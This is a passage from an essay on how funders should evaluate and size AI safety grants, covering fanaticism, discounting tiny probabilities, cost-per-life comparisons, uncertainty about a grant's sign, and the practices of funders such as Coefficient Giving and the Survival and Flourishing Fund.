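*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless option. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can give $2,000 to bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or to research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson thinks it is the better choice however low the chance, and his argument does not assume that people should maximise expected value.

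He begins by questioning the opposing intuition, since people handle small probabilities badly. For example, jurors are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a one in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance is one in a million.

Wilkinson then considers what people who reject fanaticism must accept. One of his arguments starts from the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every payoff in both is doubled, at least when the payoffs are in units of moral value. People who reject fanaticism must either give up this principle or let an arbitrarily small difference in probability outweigh any difference in the size of the prize.

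His strongest argument uses the history of the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone prefers a safe good to a tiny chance of a vast one. The total value of the world includes how well life went in the Indus Valley, which they can't affect and know little about. Wilkinson shows that if their uncertainty about it has very heavy tails of the right shape, adding it to both options gives the risky one at least as high a chance as the safe one of reaching any level of total value, and a higher chance of reaching some levels. Nearly every theory of choice then favours the risky option. Yet the person also knows that they would prefer the safe option again if they learned how well life in the Indus Valley went, whatever the answer turned out to be.

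Russell (2021) raises the most serious objection in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Arguments of this kind rely on general principles that conflict with fanaticism. One is separability, the principle that which option is better should not depend on what happens in places nobody can affect. In lottery W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, W creates 2ⁿ happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each creates one fewer life than W for every n, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy are together better than X here and Y there.

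Russell then lets X and Y depend on one extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many lives as W. If it lands tails, they swap. Each lottery still has the right odds, because it creates 1 life half the time, 3 a quarter of the time, 7 an eighth of the time and so on. Together, X and Y always create 1 + 2W − 1 = 2W lives, as many as two copies of W. Since the two pairs always produce the same result, X and Y together can't be better than two copies of W, so separability can't hold in general.

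A defender of fanaticism can restrict separability so that it doesn't apply to lotteries like W, which have infinite expected value, and Russell shows that suitably restricted principles again support fanaticism. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. Since every consistent position has strange results, a funder has good reason to prefer grants that are justified either way.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

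In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes the most direct solution, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes. Both this idea and the question of where to set the threshold are three centuries old. Kosonen lists several proposed thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose one in 144,768. Monton's own threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of fifty tails in a row, though he thinks people may reasonably differ.

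Under Monton's threshold for ignoring small probabilities, Pascal can keep his wallet. He gave one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger had magic powers and would keep his promise, which is below the threshold, and one in a quadrillion that the mugger had the powers at all, which is above it. If Pascal had made the first probability ten times higher, he would have had to hand over his wallet, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten.

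A deeper problem is that any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. Kosonen's example is extinction between one and two o'clock in the afternoon on 4 January 2055. Extinction in any particular hour has a tiny probability, so someone who applied the rule hour by hour could ignore even a very high total risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and an equally small risk of a far worse one.

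Kosonen tests more careful versions of the rule and finds a serious problem in each. One version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end except to break ties. This solves the problem of description, because splitting an outcome into hours doesn't change its place in the ranking. Its main fault, Kosonen explains in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, is that a trader can lead someone who follows it through a series of choices that ends with them paying for something they could have kept for free.

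Tail discounting doesn't undermine the case for AI safety grants, because it ignores only improbable extremes, and a risk of catastrophe of, say, 10% is far more probable than that. If the rule ignores the worst 0.01% and best 0.01% of the probability distribution, catastrophe still accounts for 9.99 percentage points of what remains. A grant that lowers the risk by 0.05 basis points lowers that figure by the same amount, so the grant's benefit counts almost in full.

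A different version of discounting small probabilities does weaken the case for safety grants. It ignores improbable states of the world, so what matters is how likely a grant is to make a difference. In one state the catastrophe happens whatever the funder does, in another it never happens, and in a third the grant prevents it. Under this version, if the third state is improbable enough, the funder should ignore it and buy bednets instead. Kosonen considers this the best argument from small probabilities against working on existential risk.

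But it can lead people to choose an option that is plainly worse. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and humanity will last one billion years unless a space programme succeeds. One programme gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. Another gives a 4% chance of two billion and a 1% chance of five billion. They differ only if a certain event with a 1% probability occurs, when the first gives five billion years and the second only two. So the first is sometimes better and never worse. The rule compares each programme with doing nothing, drops both five-billion-year states, and rescales the rest. The scores are

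(0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 = 1.03 for the first programme,

(0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 = 1.04 for the second.

The rule therefore picks the second.

### Which acts to count together

Whether a chance falls below a threshold also depends on what a funder treats as a single act. The table applies Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 (one basis point) and Condorcet's threshold to the original estimates for grants A, B and C.

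| Decision | Chance of preventing a catastrophe | Counts at 1 in 10,000? | Counts at 1 in 144,768? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant A, $200,000 | 1 in 690,000 | No | No |
| $1 million of grant C | 1 in 189,000 | No | No |
| Grant B, $5 million | 1 in 27,600 | No | Yes |
| Grant C, $100 million | 1 in 1,900 | Yes | Yes |

Under either threshold, a funder would count the institute's full benefit if it approved $100 million in one decision, but none of that benefit if it approved the same money in a hundred separate instalments. Seventy grants like A would pass Buffon's threshold if assessed as one programme, though none passes alone. All four decisions easily pass Monton's threshold.

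Groups of people face the same problem. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. Suppose 100,000 operators each have an independent one in 50,000 chance. If they all fire, they have an 86% chance of success. But if firing costs something and each operator ignores chances below one in 10,000, nobody fires.

The obvious remedy is for each operator to consider what the whole group could achieve. Kosonen argues that this also supports the case for funding AI safety, because everyone working on the problem together is much more likely to prevent a catastrophe than any one donor is. At 0.05 basis points per $1 million, $1 billion would have a one in 200 chance of preventing one. Anyone who rejects the remedy has to accept that the asteroid hits, so the argument from making no difference fails either way.

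A drawback of the remedy is that someone has to decide who belongs to the group. Kosonen asks whether it includes small children, or intelligent aliens who face a similar choice. If it does, what one person should do depends on the decisions of strangers they can't affect, much as it does for the timid. For a funder, the natural group is everyone trying to prevent the same catastrophe, and the exact boundary hardly matters at these probabilities.

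Counting many people's acts together doesn't strengthen the case for accepting the mugger's offer. If a billion people each accept it, the chance that any of them gets the reward is no higher than it is for one person, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. By contrast, more asteroid defences or more AI safety research can raise the chance of success.

Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, reaches a related conclusion about one person's choices over time. If people considered each choice as part of a series, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to take the option with the highest expected value every time. This reasoning works best when the series is long enough to make successes likely. A donor would need about 7 quadrillion independent offers like the mugger's to have an even chance of one success.

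Grouping only determines whether a small chance should count. It doesn't increase that chance, so a weak grant is no better for belonging to a strong field, and funders still have to compare marginal returns.

### The cost of saving a life

The argument so far has been about vast payoffs, but a funder can test AI safety without them by counting only people alive today. At 0.05 basis points per $1 million, $1 million lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.000005. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of lives saved is

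0.000005 × 8 billion = 40,000,

or $25 per life. Midtermist12, a commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), puts the cost of saving a life through the charities that GiveWell recommends at about $5,000. That is 200 times as much. The case for the AI grant therefore survives if its true effect is up to 200 times smaller than the estimate, but no more.

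The result depends heavily on its inputs, and the 0.05 is invented. Kosonen uses a much lower figure from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who suggest that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1% and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth. Those minimums work out to 0.0001 basis points per $1 million, which is 1/500 of the invented figure.

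| Assumptions | Cost per expected life | Advantage over $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 basis points per $1 million, everyone dies | $25 | 200 times |
| Half of catastrophes kill everyone, the rest nobody | $50 | 100 times |
| Effect ten times smaller, everyone dies | $250 | 20 times |
| Greaves and MacAskill's conservative figures | $12,500 | 0.4 times |

The health charities do better in the last row. The two philosophers meant their figures as cautious minimums. Kosonen cites a median expert estimate of 5% for an AI catastrophe. Replacing 0.1% with 5% and leaving the rest unchanged lowers the cost to $250. So the comparison depends mainly on how much risk a dollar can remove.

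The figure of 8 billion deaths assumes that the catastrophe is extinction and comes soon. An AI takeover might instead leave people alive but powerless, which would be terrible but would not kill 8 billion people. The calculation also treats all deaths alike. Bednets mostly save young children, who might gain 60 years of life, while the average person alive might lose 40 in an extinction. Counting years instead of lives would reduce the advantage from 200 times to about 133 times.

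The $5,000 figure has changed over time and leaves out some benefits. According to Wilkinson, GiveWell estimated in 2019 that the Against Malaria Foundation prevented a young child's death for every $3,710, or produced an equivalent total benefit for every $1,690 when other health gains were included. At $1,690, the advantage drops to 68 times. A funder who is unsure about the AI estimate by a factor of 100 could reasonably choose bednets, but the reason would be doubt about the estimate, not the calculation's reliance on an astronomical payoff.

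Governments can justify spending on AI safety more easily than philanthropists can. In a paper summarised by Impatient_Longtermist, the economist Charles Jones notes that American policymakers value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. He concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP each year on reducing AI risk, even if only people alive now count. A philanthropist could save 2,000 lives by giving the same $10 million to health charities, and so needs a much better return from AI safety than a government does.

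The case also doesn't require value to be unlimited. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the risk of extinction. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal for even a small reduction in that risk, and might prefer not to build the technology if some risk remained. The possible gains can outweigh extinction only if the benefit of growing wealth has no upper limit. Limiting value, which protects against Pascal's mugging, therefore makes the planner more cautious about AI.

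### How much the far future adds

Counting future generations would make the case much stronger, but how much stronger depends on how long a grant's benefit lasts. Averting one catastrophe achieves less if another follows, or if the world would later have ended up in the same condition anyway. If each year there is a probability r that some event wipes out the difference a grant made, the benefit lasts 1/r years on average. That is 100 years if r is 1% and a million years if r is one in a million.

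Nobody knows r, and averaging over the possibilities brings small probabilities back in. If a funder is 99% sure that r is 1% and gives a 1% chance to one in a million, the expected duration is

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years.

About 99% of that total comes from the possibility that the funder considers 1% likely. A 1% chance is not Pascalian, but the case would be if the chance were one in a billion and the million years were a trillion trillion. A funder that wants to avoid fanaticism can count only the futures it considers reasonably likely and check whether the grant is still worth making.

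The philosopher David Thorstad raises a problem for people who think the risk of extinction is high, which Kosonen sets out using a simple model. Let every century in which humanity survives have the same value, v, and carry the same risk, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Someone who removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, because humanity can then expect 1/r centuries including this one. The gain is

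f × r × v/r = f × v.

Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century, however high that risk is, because a higher risk makes prevention more useful but shortens the future to the same degree.

Pessimists can avoid this if the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. Surviving this century is then worth v divided by the later, lower risk. AI is one reason to expect such a change, since the risk might be high while AI is being developed and fall afterwards. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false. The next table shows how much the results depend on this hypothesis when $1 million removes 0.05 basis points of risk and the population stays at 11 billion, with each person living for 80 years.

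| Risk in each later century | Centuries gained by surviving this one | Expected lives saved per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 137,500 |
| 10% | 10 | 687,500 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 687.5 million |

Counting future people multiplies the earlier total of 40,000 lives by about 17 if the risk stays at 10%, and by about 17,000 if it falls to 0.01%. Thorstad's argument therefore removes the astronomical numbers but leaves a useful gain. Even at Greaves and MacAskill's conservative rate of risk reduction, the cost per life would be about $730 if the risk stayed at 10% and $3,600 if it stayed at 50%, both below $5,000.

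Kosonen makes a similar point about futures full of digital minds or settlers on other planets, which some people would dismiss as too unlikely to count. She assumes that $10,000 would either save 2.5 lives through bednets or lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in 10 billion. The two options break even if 25 billion people live after the next century, which requires humanity to last only about 265 years in expectation, even if everyone stays on Earth.

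All these sums give equal weight to people who are already alive and people who will exist only if humanity survives. A funder who rejects that assumption has to rely on the $25.

### When the sign is unknown

So far every calculation has assumed that the grant helps. Greaves uses "cluelessness" to mean being unable to tell whether an act will do more good than harm overall, and she separates a harmless kind from a serious one. In the harmless kind, the unknown effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road may change when their children are conceived and so alter history, but there is no more reason to expect a bad result than a good one. In the serious kind, there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, safety research might prevent a disaster, but it might also speed up AI progress, one of the harms that the ARM Fund tries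 to screen out.

Someone in this position may not have a single probability for each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. A common way to represent them is with a set of probability assignments that the evidence allows. One decision rule, maximality, permits any option unless another is better on every assignment in the set. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued in 2021 that this rule may not require a donor to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to a charity that grants wishes to sick children, because the long-run effects of both are so uncertain.

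Suppose a funder has three models of grant B, the model-testing group. Per $1 million, the grant removes 0.10 basis points of risk in the first model and 0.04 in the second, but adds 0.02 in the third because weak tests reassure regulators about dangerous systems. Under maximality, the funder may make the grant or keep the money. The two options are not tied, because any small improvement to one would break a tie. If the group removed another 0.01 basis points in every model, the grant would still add risk in the third, and maximality would still permit either choice.

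Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 work on unawareness goes further. He argues that people haven't thought of many possible consequences of their actions and understand others only very vaguely. Their lists of outcomes are therefore incomplete before they assign any probabilities, and they have no good reason to assume that the missing outcomes cancel out. On his view, someone who cares impartially about all consequences will often have no reason to favour one option over another. AI safety is a hard case for anyone who disagrees, since a funder in 2015 could hardly have listed the ways its grants would affect the AI industry of 2026.

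One reply is to calculate how much weight the harmful model would need for grant B to do harm overall. If the funder splits the remaining weight equally between the two favourable models, they average 0.07, and the harmful model would need more than 78% (0.07 ÷ 0.09). A funder who finds a weight that high unreasonable can make the grant without settling on an exact figure. DiGiovanni could object that models nobody has thought of also deserve some weight, and no calculation can rule that out. But the objection is much stronger against claims about the next million years than against claims about whether a testing group will mislead regulators within five years.

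A funder who can't tell whether a grant is better than keeping the money can often still compare two versions of the grant. Grant B with the extra 0.01 basis points is better than the original in all three models, so the funder should insist on the improvement. Many unknowns also affect competing grants in the same way. If two groups would publish similar research and hire from the same pool, any effect on the speed of AI progress is roughly the same for both, and the funder can choose between them based on their other effects.

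Alternatively, a funder can set aside the effects it can't judge and decide based on the rest. This works well for bednets, whose immediate effect is clearly good. It helps less with AI safety, where the possible harms are part of the immediate effect, so a funder who relies on this method alone will probably give to health. A funder who stays with AI safety can pay to find out which model is right. For grant B, it could pay a second group to plant dangerous behaviour in AI models and see whether the tests detect it. If the tests miss most of it, the third model deserves more weight, and the funder can withhold the rest of the $5 million.

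## Deciding how large each grant should be

A funder that has decided to support a proposal still has to choose an amount. Applicants request a sum, but giving half or twice that much might do more good.

### Equal marginal returns

If a funder splits a fixed budget between two grants, and the last dollar in the first does more good than the last dollar in the second, moving a dollar from the second to the first would raise the total good. Under the rule of equal marginal returns, the funder keeps moving money until the last dollar does equal good in both grants, or until one grant has shrunk to nothing.

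With logarithmic returns the rule gives an exact split. Let the two grants be x and y million dollars and let their benefits be

a × ln(1 + x/k) and b × ln(1 + y/k),

where a and b reflect how good the two teams are and k controls how quickly returns diminish. The marginal returns are then a/(k + x) and b/(k + y). Setting them equal gives

(k + x)/(k + y) = a/b.

So the funder adds k to the budget for each team, divides the total in the ratio a to b, and subtracts k from each share. If a = 2.96, b = 1.48 and k = $20 million, the second team removes half as much risk as the first at any grant size. A budget of $60 million then becomes a total of $100 million, which splits into $66.7 million and $33.3 million. Subtracting $20 million from each leaves grants of $46.7 million and $13.3 million. At those sizes, another $1 million to either team would remove about 0.044 basis points of risk.

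This split removes 4.32 basis points in all, compared with 4.10 if the better team gets everything and 4.07 if each team gets half. If the budget is $20 million or less, the second team should get nothing, because its first dollar would do less good than the better team's last.

### Sizing grant C

Suppose that, after correcting for error, spending x million dollars on grant C, the $100 million institute, produces a benefit of 2.96 × ln(1 + x/20) basis points. Its marginal return is then 2.96/(20 + x) basis points per million dollars.

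| Size of grant C | Basis points removed | Average per $1 million | Marginal return per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.2 | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| $39 million | 3.2 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| $70 million | 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| $100 million | 5.3 | 0.053 | 0.025 |

If the funding bar is 0.05 basis points per million dollars, the full $100 million request passes on its average return, but its last dollar does only about half the good it could do elsewhere. The marginal return falls to the bar when 2.96/(20 + x) = 0.05, which gives x = 39.2, so the grant should be about $39 million. The other $61 million would remove 2.1 basis points if given to the institute and 3.0 if spent on grants that just meet the bar.

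The funder doesn't need to find this figure exactly. Giving $30 million or $50 million instead of $39 million wastes the equivalent of less than $1 million spent at the bar, while giving the full $100 million wastes about $19 million. The easiest way to get a rough idea of the curve is to ask the institute what it would do with $20 million, $40 million and $100 million.

The right grant size also depends on the bar. At a bar of 0.03 the institute should get $79 million, and at 0.10 it should get less than $10 million. A funder that expects much more money to enter the field, and therefore the bar to fall, has reason to give the same institute a larger grant.

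### Projects with a minimum size

The logarithmic curve, which makes the first dollar the most valuable, does not fit a project with large fixed costs. Suppose the institute had to spend $15 million on secure premises and computers before research could begin. If the funder cautiously gave only $20 million, $5 million would be left for research. The grant would remove 0.66 basis points, or 0.033 per $1 million, which is below the bar. A $54 million grant would cover the fixed cost and the same $39 million of research as before, and its average return of 0.059 per $1 million would clear the bar. If the fixed cost were above $25 million, the funder should give nothing, because even the best grant size would have an average return below the bar.

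Equalizing marginal returns can produce a bad allocation when projects have minimum sizes. If a funder splits $20 million equally between two such institutes, each is below its minimum size and achieves nothing. The marginal return is zero at both, so the split satisfies the rule even though it is the worst possible. Giving the whole $20 million to one institute would produce at least some research. A funder facing minimum sizes therefore has to compare total returns, and will usually do best by funding fewer projects fully.

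Applicants benefit from claiming that they need to be large, but Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to work on the theory of making AI systems safe, gives unusually specific reasons. AI companies may share unreleased models only with groups that have invested heavily in security, and a big organisation can spread that cost over many projects. Automating research also takes engineering that small nonprofits struggle to pay for. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, and expects them to make faster progress together than in several organisations that exchange ideas every six months.

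The security argument fits the fixed-cost model well. The argument about exchanging ideas is weaker, because two of Resolution's founding groups, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the nonprofit Timaeus, were still separate during the collaboration that Resolution gives as its main example.

### What science funders have found

The AISI team had also run a programme of the opposite kind, the Alignment Project, which chose 60 projects for its first cohort. When UK AISI announced them in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme's total funding was £27 million, so the average grant could be at most £450,000. Nobody has compared the results of many small AI safety grants with those of a few large ones, but there is better data on science grants.

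Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, followed 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution. They fitted the curve

impact = a × funding^b.

Suppose a researcher's impact is proportional to their funding raised to the power b. A funder then gets more from many small grants if b is below 1, because each extra dollar adds less than the one before, and should concentrate its money if b is above 1. One study measured impact in four ways, including total papers and the number of very highly cited papers. Eleven of its twelve estimates of b were below 1, seven of them by a statistically clear margin. In ecology and evolution, b was 0.39 for papers, so a researcher with twice the funding published about 31% more. Two small grants also produced 20% more high-impact papers than one grant twice the size.

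Better researchers probably win larger grants, which would make money look more productive than it is. Consistent with this, researchers whose grants grew between the two halves of the study did not publish more on average. But the grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork while universities paid the professors, so a professor who lost a grant could still write papers. A nonprofit closes if it loses its funding. The Canadian results are therefore better evidence about whether to enlarge a grant than about whether to make one at all.

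Funding explained at most 28% of the variation in impact, and there were faint signs of a minimum grant size, since extra money brought no gain below roughly $16,000 to $25,000 a year. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* also reports a minimum threshold for research teams of around five to eight members, with no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more productive per person. The main exception is equipment. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples of expensive resources that advance whole fields, and AI safety researchers need more computing power than small grants can buy.

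In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Those who would give up more presumably expect to do more with the money. Bertolotti and colleagues estimated from the answers that a researcher at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th percentile in the same broad field. They calculated that moving existing funds and duties to the right people within each field could raise scientific output by about 160%, as much as a 40% increase in total funding would.

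Even with talent this unequal, budgets in the allocation that maximised output varied about 18% less than they do now. The gain came from matching money to people. The average researcher's budget was about $70,000 away from its best level, roughly half the average budget. Rank, past publications and personal characteristics did little to predict who had too much or too little. Bertolotti and colleagues treat their results as upper bounds, and their method measures what researchers believe about their own productivity. Still, if a CV is such a poor guide to how much money a scientist can use well, a funder may have to find out by giving some money and watching the results.

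### Paying in stages

A staged grant releases part of the money only if the project meets agreed conditions. Suppose grant C's recipient is equally likely to hire well, which would raise the 2.96 in the grant's benefit formula to 4.44, or badly, which would lower it to 1.48. The right grant size is then $68.8 million if the hiring goes well and $9.6 million if it goes badly. A funder can pay $9.6 million at the start and another $59.2 million if the hiring goes well. It still spends $39.2 million on average, but removes 3.6 basis points instead of 3.2.

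This 12% gain assumes that the funder learns the truth from the first stage and that waiting does no harm. The first payment must also exceed any fixed cost. If the institute needed $15 million before starting research, the funder would learn very little from paying $9.6 million. Small exploratory grants work on the same principle, but here the funder is already committed and is using the stages to set the amount.

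Coefficient Giving used this structure for its largest AI safety grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million, about a third of the total, that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside researchers and shared infrastructure. If returns diminish, the conditional third would do the least good per dollar, so it is the right part to hold back. The large base lets Resolution make credible job offers to people who would have to leave secure positions.

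The conditions test whether Resolution can use the money, but not whether its research succeeds. That is understandable, since hiring results appear within months and theoretical results may take years. But an organisation that must hire to unlock funds may hire too quickly, and hiring staff is weak evidence that it is reducing risk. A funder could add a condition on the research, such as an outside review of the first year's work, although a long review would slow down a project that needs results before AI advances too far.

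### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund sets amounts

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is one of the few funders that write down a benefit curve for each applicant, and its software turns the curves into grants. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators took part in the 2025 round. Each drew curves showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding for an application, then revised them after discussion with the others. Jaan Tallinn, who supplied the money, drew similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he valued letting each of them direct another dollar.

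In earlier rounds, an evaluator set a curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which another dollar would be worth nothing, and how much the curve should bend between those points. The software handed out $1,000 at a time. It gave the money to the evaluator whose next dollar Tallinn valued most, and that evaluator's curves determined which application received it. Both curves then moved down a step, and the software repeated this until the budget ran out.

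With one evaluator and two applications, the grants should be sized to give equal marginal returns. Suppose the first dollar to group P is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. For group Q, the value starts at 6 and reaches zero at $500,000. P receives the first $400,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6. The rest is split so that the next dollar to each group stays equal in value. With a budget of $950,000, P ends up with $700,000 and Q with $250,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 3.

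Because each evaluator directs a share of the money, an application can succeed with one enthusiastic supporter and no consensus. This is nearly the opposite of the ARM Fund's method of averaging scores. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, got $1.56 million from a panel of three evaluators and only $46,000 from the main panel of six. The process now also includes a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves, which suits groups with broad but moderate support. This simulated evaluator directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million total.

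The three-number curve rewards applicants who ask for more. If the first dollar is worth 10 and funding stops when the next dollar is worth 3, a group that can use $200,000 gets $140,000. If it persuades the evaluator that it could use $400,000, it gets $280,000, because the straight line now falls half as fast. A curve that can only fall also can't represent a project with a minimum size. Evaluators who notice these problems can adjust the curves to compensate, but then the three numbers no longer measure quite what they are supposed to.

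The curves remain useful after the round. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund simulated how it would have spent another $5 million or $15 million. The biosecurity group SecureBio would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million. METR would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $990,000 of the next $10 million. Other donors can use these results to see where money would go next, although the results go out of date once someone fills those funding gaps.

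### Too few grantmakers and founders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 round. Coefficient Giving is a much larger funder. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone.

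Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. If grants still averaged $800,000, as was typical for Coefficient Giving's technical team in 2025, spending $1 billion would take 1,250 grants.

The obvious response is to make larger grants faster. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026, including more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million for an institute that will bring top mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation.

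When staff time is scarce, a funder should compare grants by how much good they do above the bar per week of staff work. At its corrected return of 0.053, Grant B removes only 0.015 basis points more than $5 million would at the bar. Grant C, at its best size, removes 1.25 basis points more than the same money would at the bar. Even if B took a week to investigate and C took six months, C would do about three times as much good above the bar per week.

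Scarce staff time can also justify giving C more than $39 million. Adding $60 million to a grant takes almost no extra work, while finding better uses for it might take a grantmaker two years. If the money would otherwise sit idle, even a return of 0.025 on the last dollar is better than nothing. If the funder could spend the money well in a later year, the bar still applies. Coefficient Giving still turns down many proposals, including good ones, to keep staff free for its priorities.

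Using temporary evaluators, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does, may not solve the shortage of grantmakers, because these evaluators choose among existing applications. Coefficient Giving increasingly looks for founders to fill the gaps it has identified. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains that this takes much more staff time, so Coefficient Giving is hiring recruiters to help.

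Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a public call for founders, is the most ambitious attempt so far. It pays for successful referrals and runs a network of talent scouts. The stages below come from the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Amount | Typical period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
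| Seed | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | Launch and expand the organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to over $200 million | Not fixed | Back an exceptional founding team or expand a proven group |

Founders can apply for the next stage whenever they are ready, perhaps after three months, which reduces the delay that is a drawback of staged grants. Coefficient Giving also urges them to talk first to people already working on the problem, because a new team inside an existing organisation may do better than a new organisation. This advice is sensible when fixed costs are high.

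### Donors of thousands and donors of billions

A donor with $5,000 can't noticeably change any group's marginal return. If grant C is $39 million, another $5,000 lowers its marginal return by less than one part in 10,000. So a donor who wants to maximize expected value should give all the money to the group with the highest marginal return rather than split it.

That group may not be the one the donor admires most. If a large funder tops up the group to a fixed budget, a small gift mostly saves the large funder money, so its effect depends on how that funder uses the savings. Small donors add more by funding work that large funders don't support, whether because those funders lack staff time or because they disagree. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes options such as Manifund, a platform whose regrantors (people who give away other donors' money) decide independently and can pay within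 days. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, but its transition to a new fund may cause delays. Someone who knows a promising researcher personally may have better information than either. Without such knowledge, spending a week researching where to give $5,000 is rarely worthwhile, and following a careful evaluator makes more sense.

A donor with $1 billion changes the returns everywhere it gives. If only ten institutes as good as C existed, each would get $100 million. Together they would remove 53 basis points, with a marginal return of 0.025. If the donor could help create ten more, each of the twenty would get $50 million and the total would rise to 74 basis points. The donor would need $2.25 billion, or $225 million each, to achieve as much with the original ten. Doubling the number of good institutes would therefore be worth another $1.25 billion, and possibly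 more, because an institute that opened only a year or two ago might not be able to spend $225 million.

New founders will probably be less capable than the ones funders already know, so the true gain is smaller. It is still large enough to justify spending heavily on recruiters, training programmes and grantmakers. A very large donor that only waits for applications will give so much to a few organisations that each extra dollar achieves much less.

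### Whether much higher spending could do harm

Some people in the field suspect that much higher spending would be harmful as well as wasteful. AI safety groups might get a reputation for extravagance, or grow beyond what their managers can handle because funders reward ambition. Resolution worries that it may be recruiting experienced researchers who could found organisations, whom the field lacks. It also expects to hire few researchers who need substantial mentoring, which could leave early-career researchers with fewer opportunities.

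The right size for a grant depends on how much good work it displaces. If half of what grant C achieves is work its staff would have done in their previous jobs, the 2.96 in its formula falls to 1.48 and the right size drops from $39 million to under $10 million. The institute's own reports would look the same in both cases, so a funder should ask where the staff will come from and what they would do otherwise.

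Displacement on its own reduces a grant's benefit without making it negative. Side effects such as damaged reputations or weakened teams elsewhere would have to add more than 0.025 basis points of risk per $1 million for the last dollar of a $100 million grant to do net harm, and more than 0.053 for the whole grant to do so. Side effects of 0.01 basis points per $1 million would lower the right size by a quarter, to about $29 million. The evidence from science is about flattening returns and gives little reason to expect negative ones. Fortin and Currie saw no plateau in their Canadian data, and they cite American work in which productivity levelled off above $700,000 a year.

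More money for research that speeds up AI progress could increase the risk, which is a reason to refuse particular grants at any size. The case for a general limit on spending is much weaker, especially for money that buys computing power or draws people from outside the field, since neither takes researchers away from other safety groups. Coefficient Giving is particularly keen to recruit founders from leading AI companies. The funder has to subtract the work these founders leave behind from the grant's benefit if they come from a company's safety team, but not if they come from a team that builds more capable models.

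## Spreading money across risks and moral views

Investors spread their savings over many companies so that one bankruptcy can't ruin them. Donors often spread their gifts too, but they have much less reason to if they want to maximize expected value.

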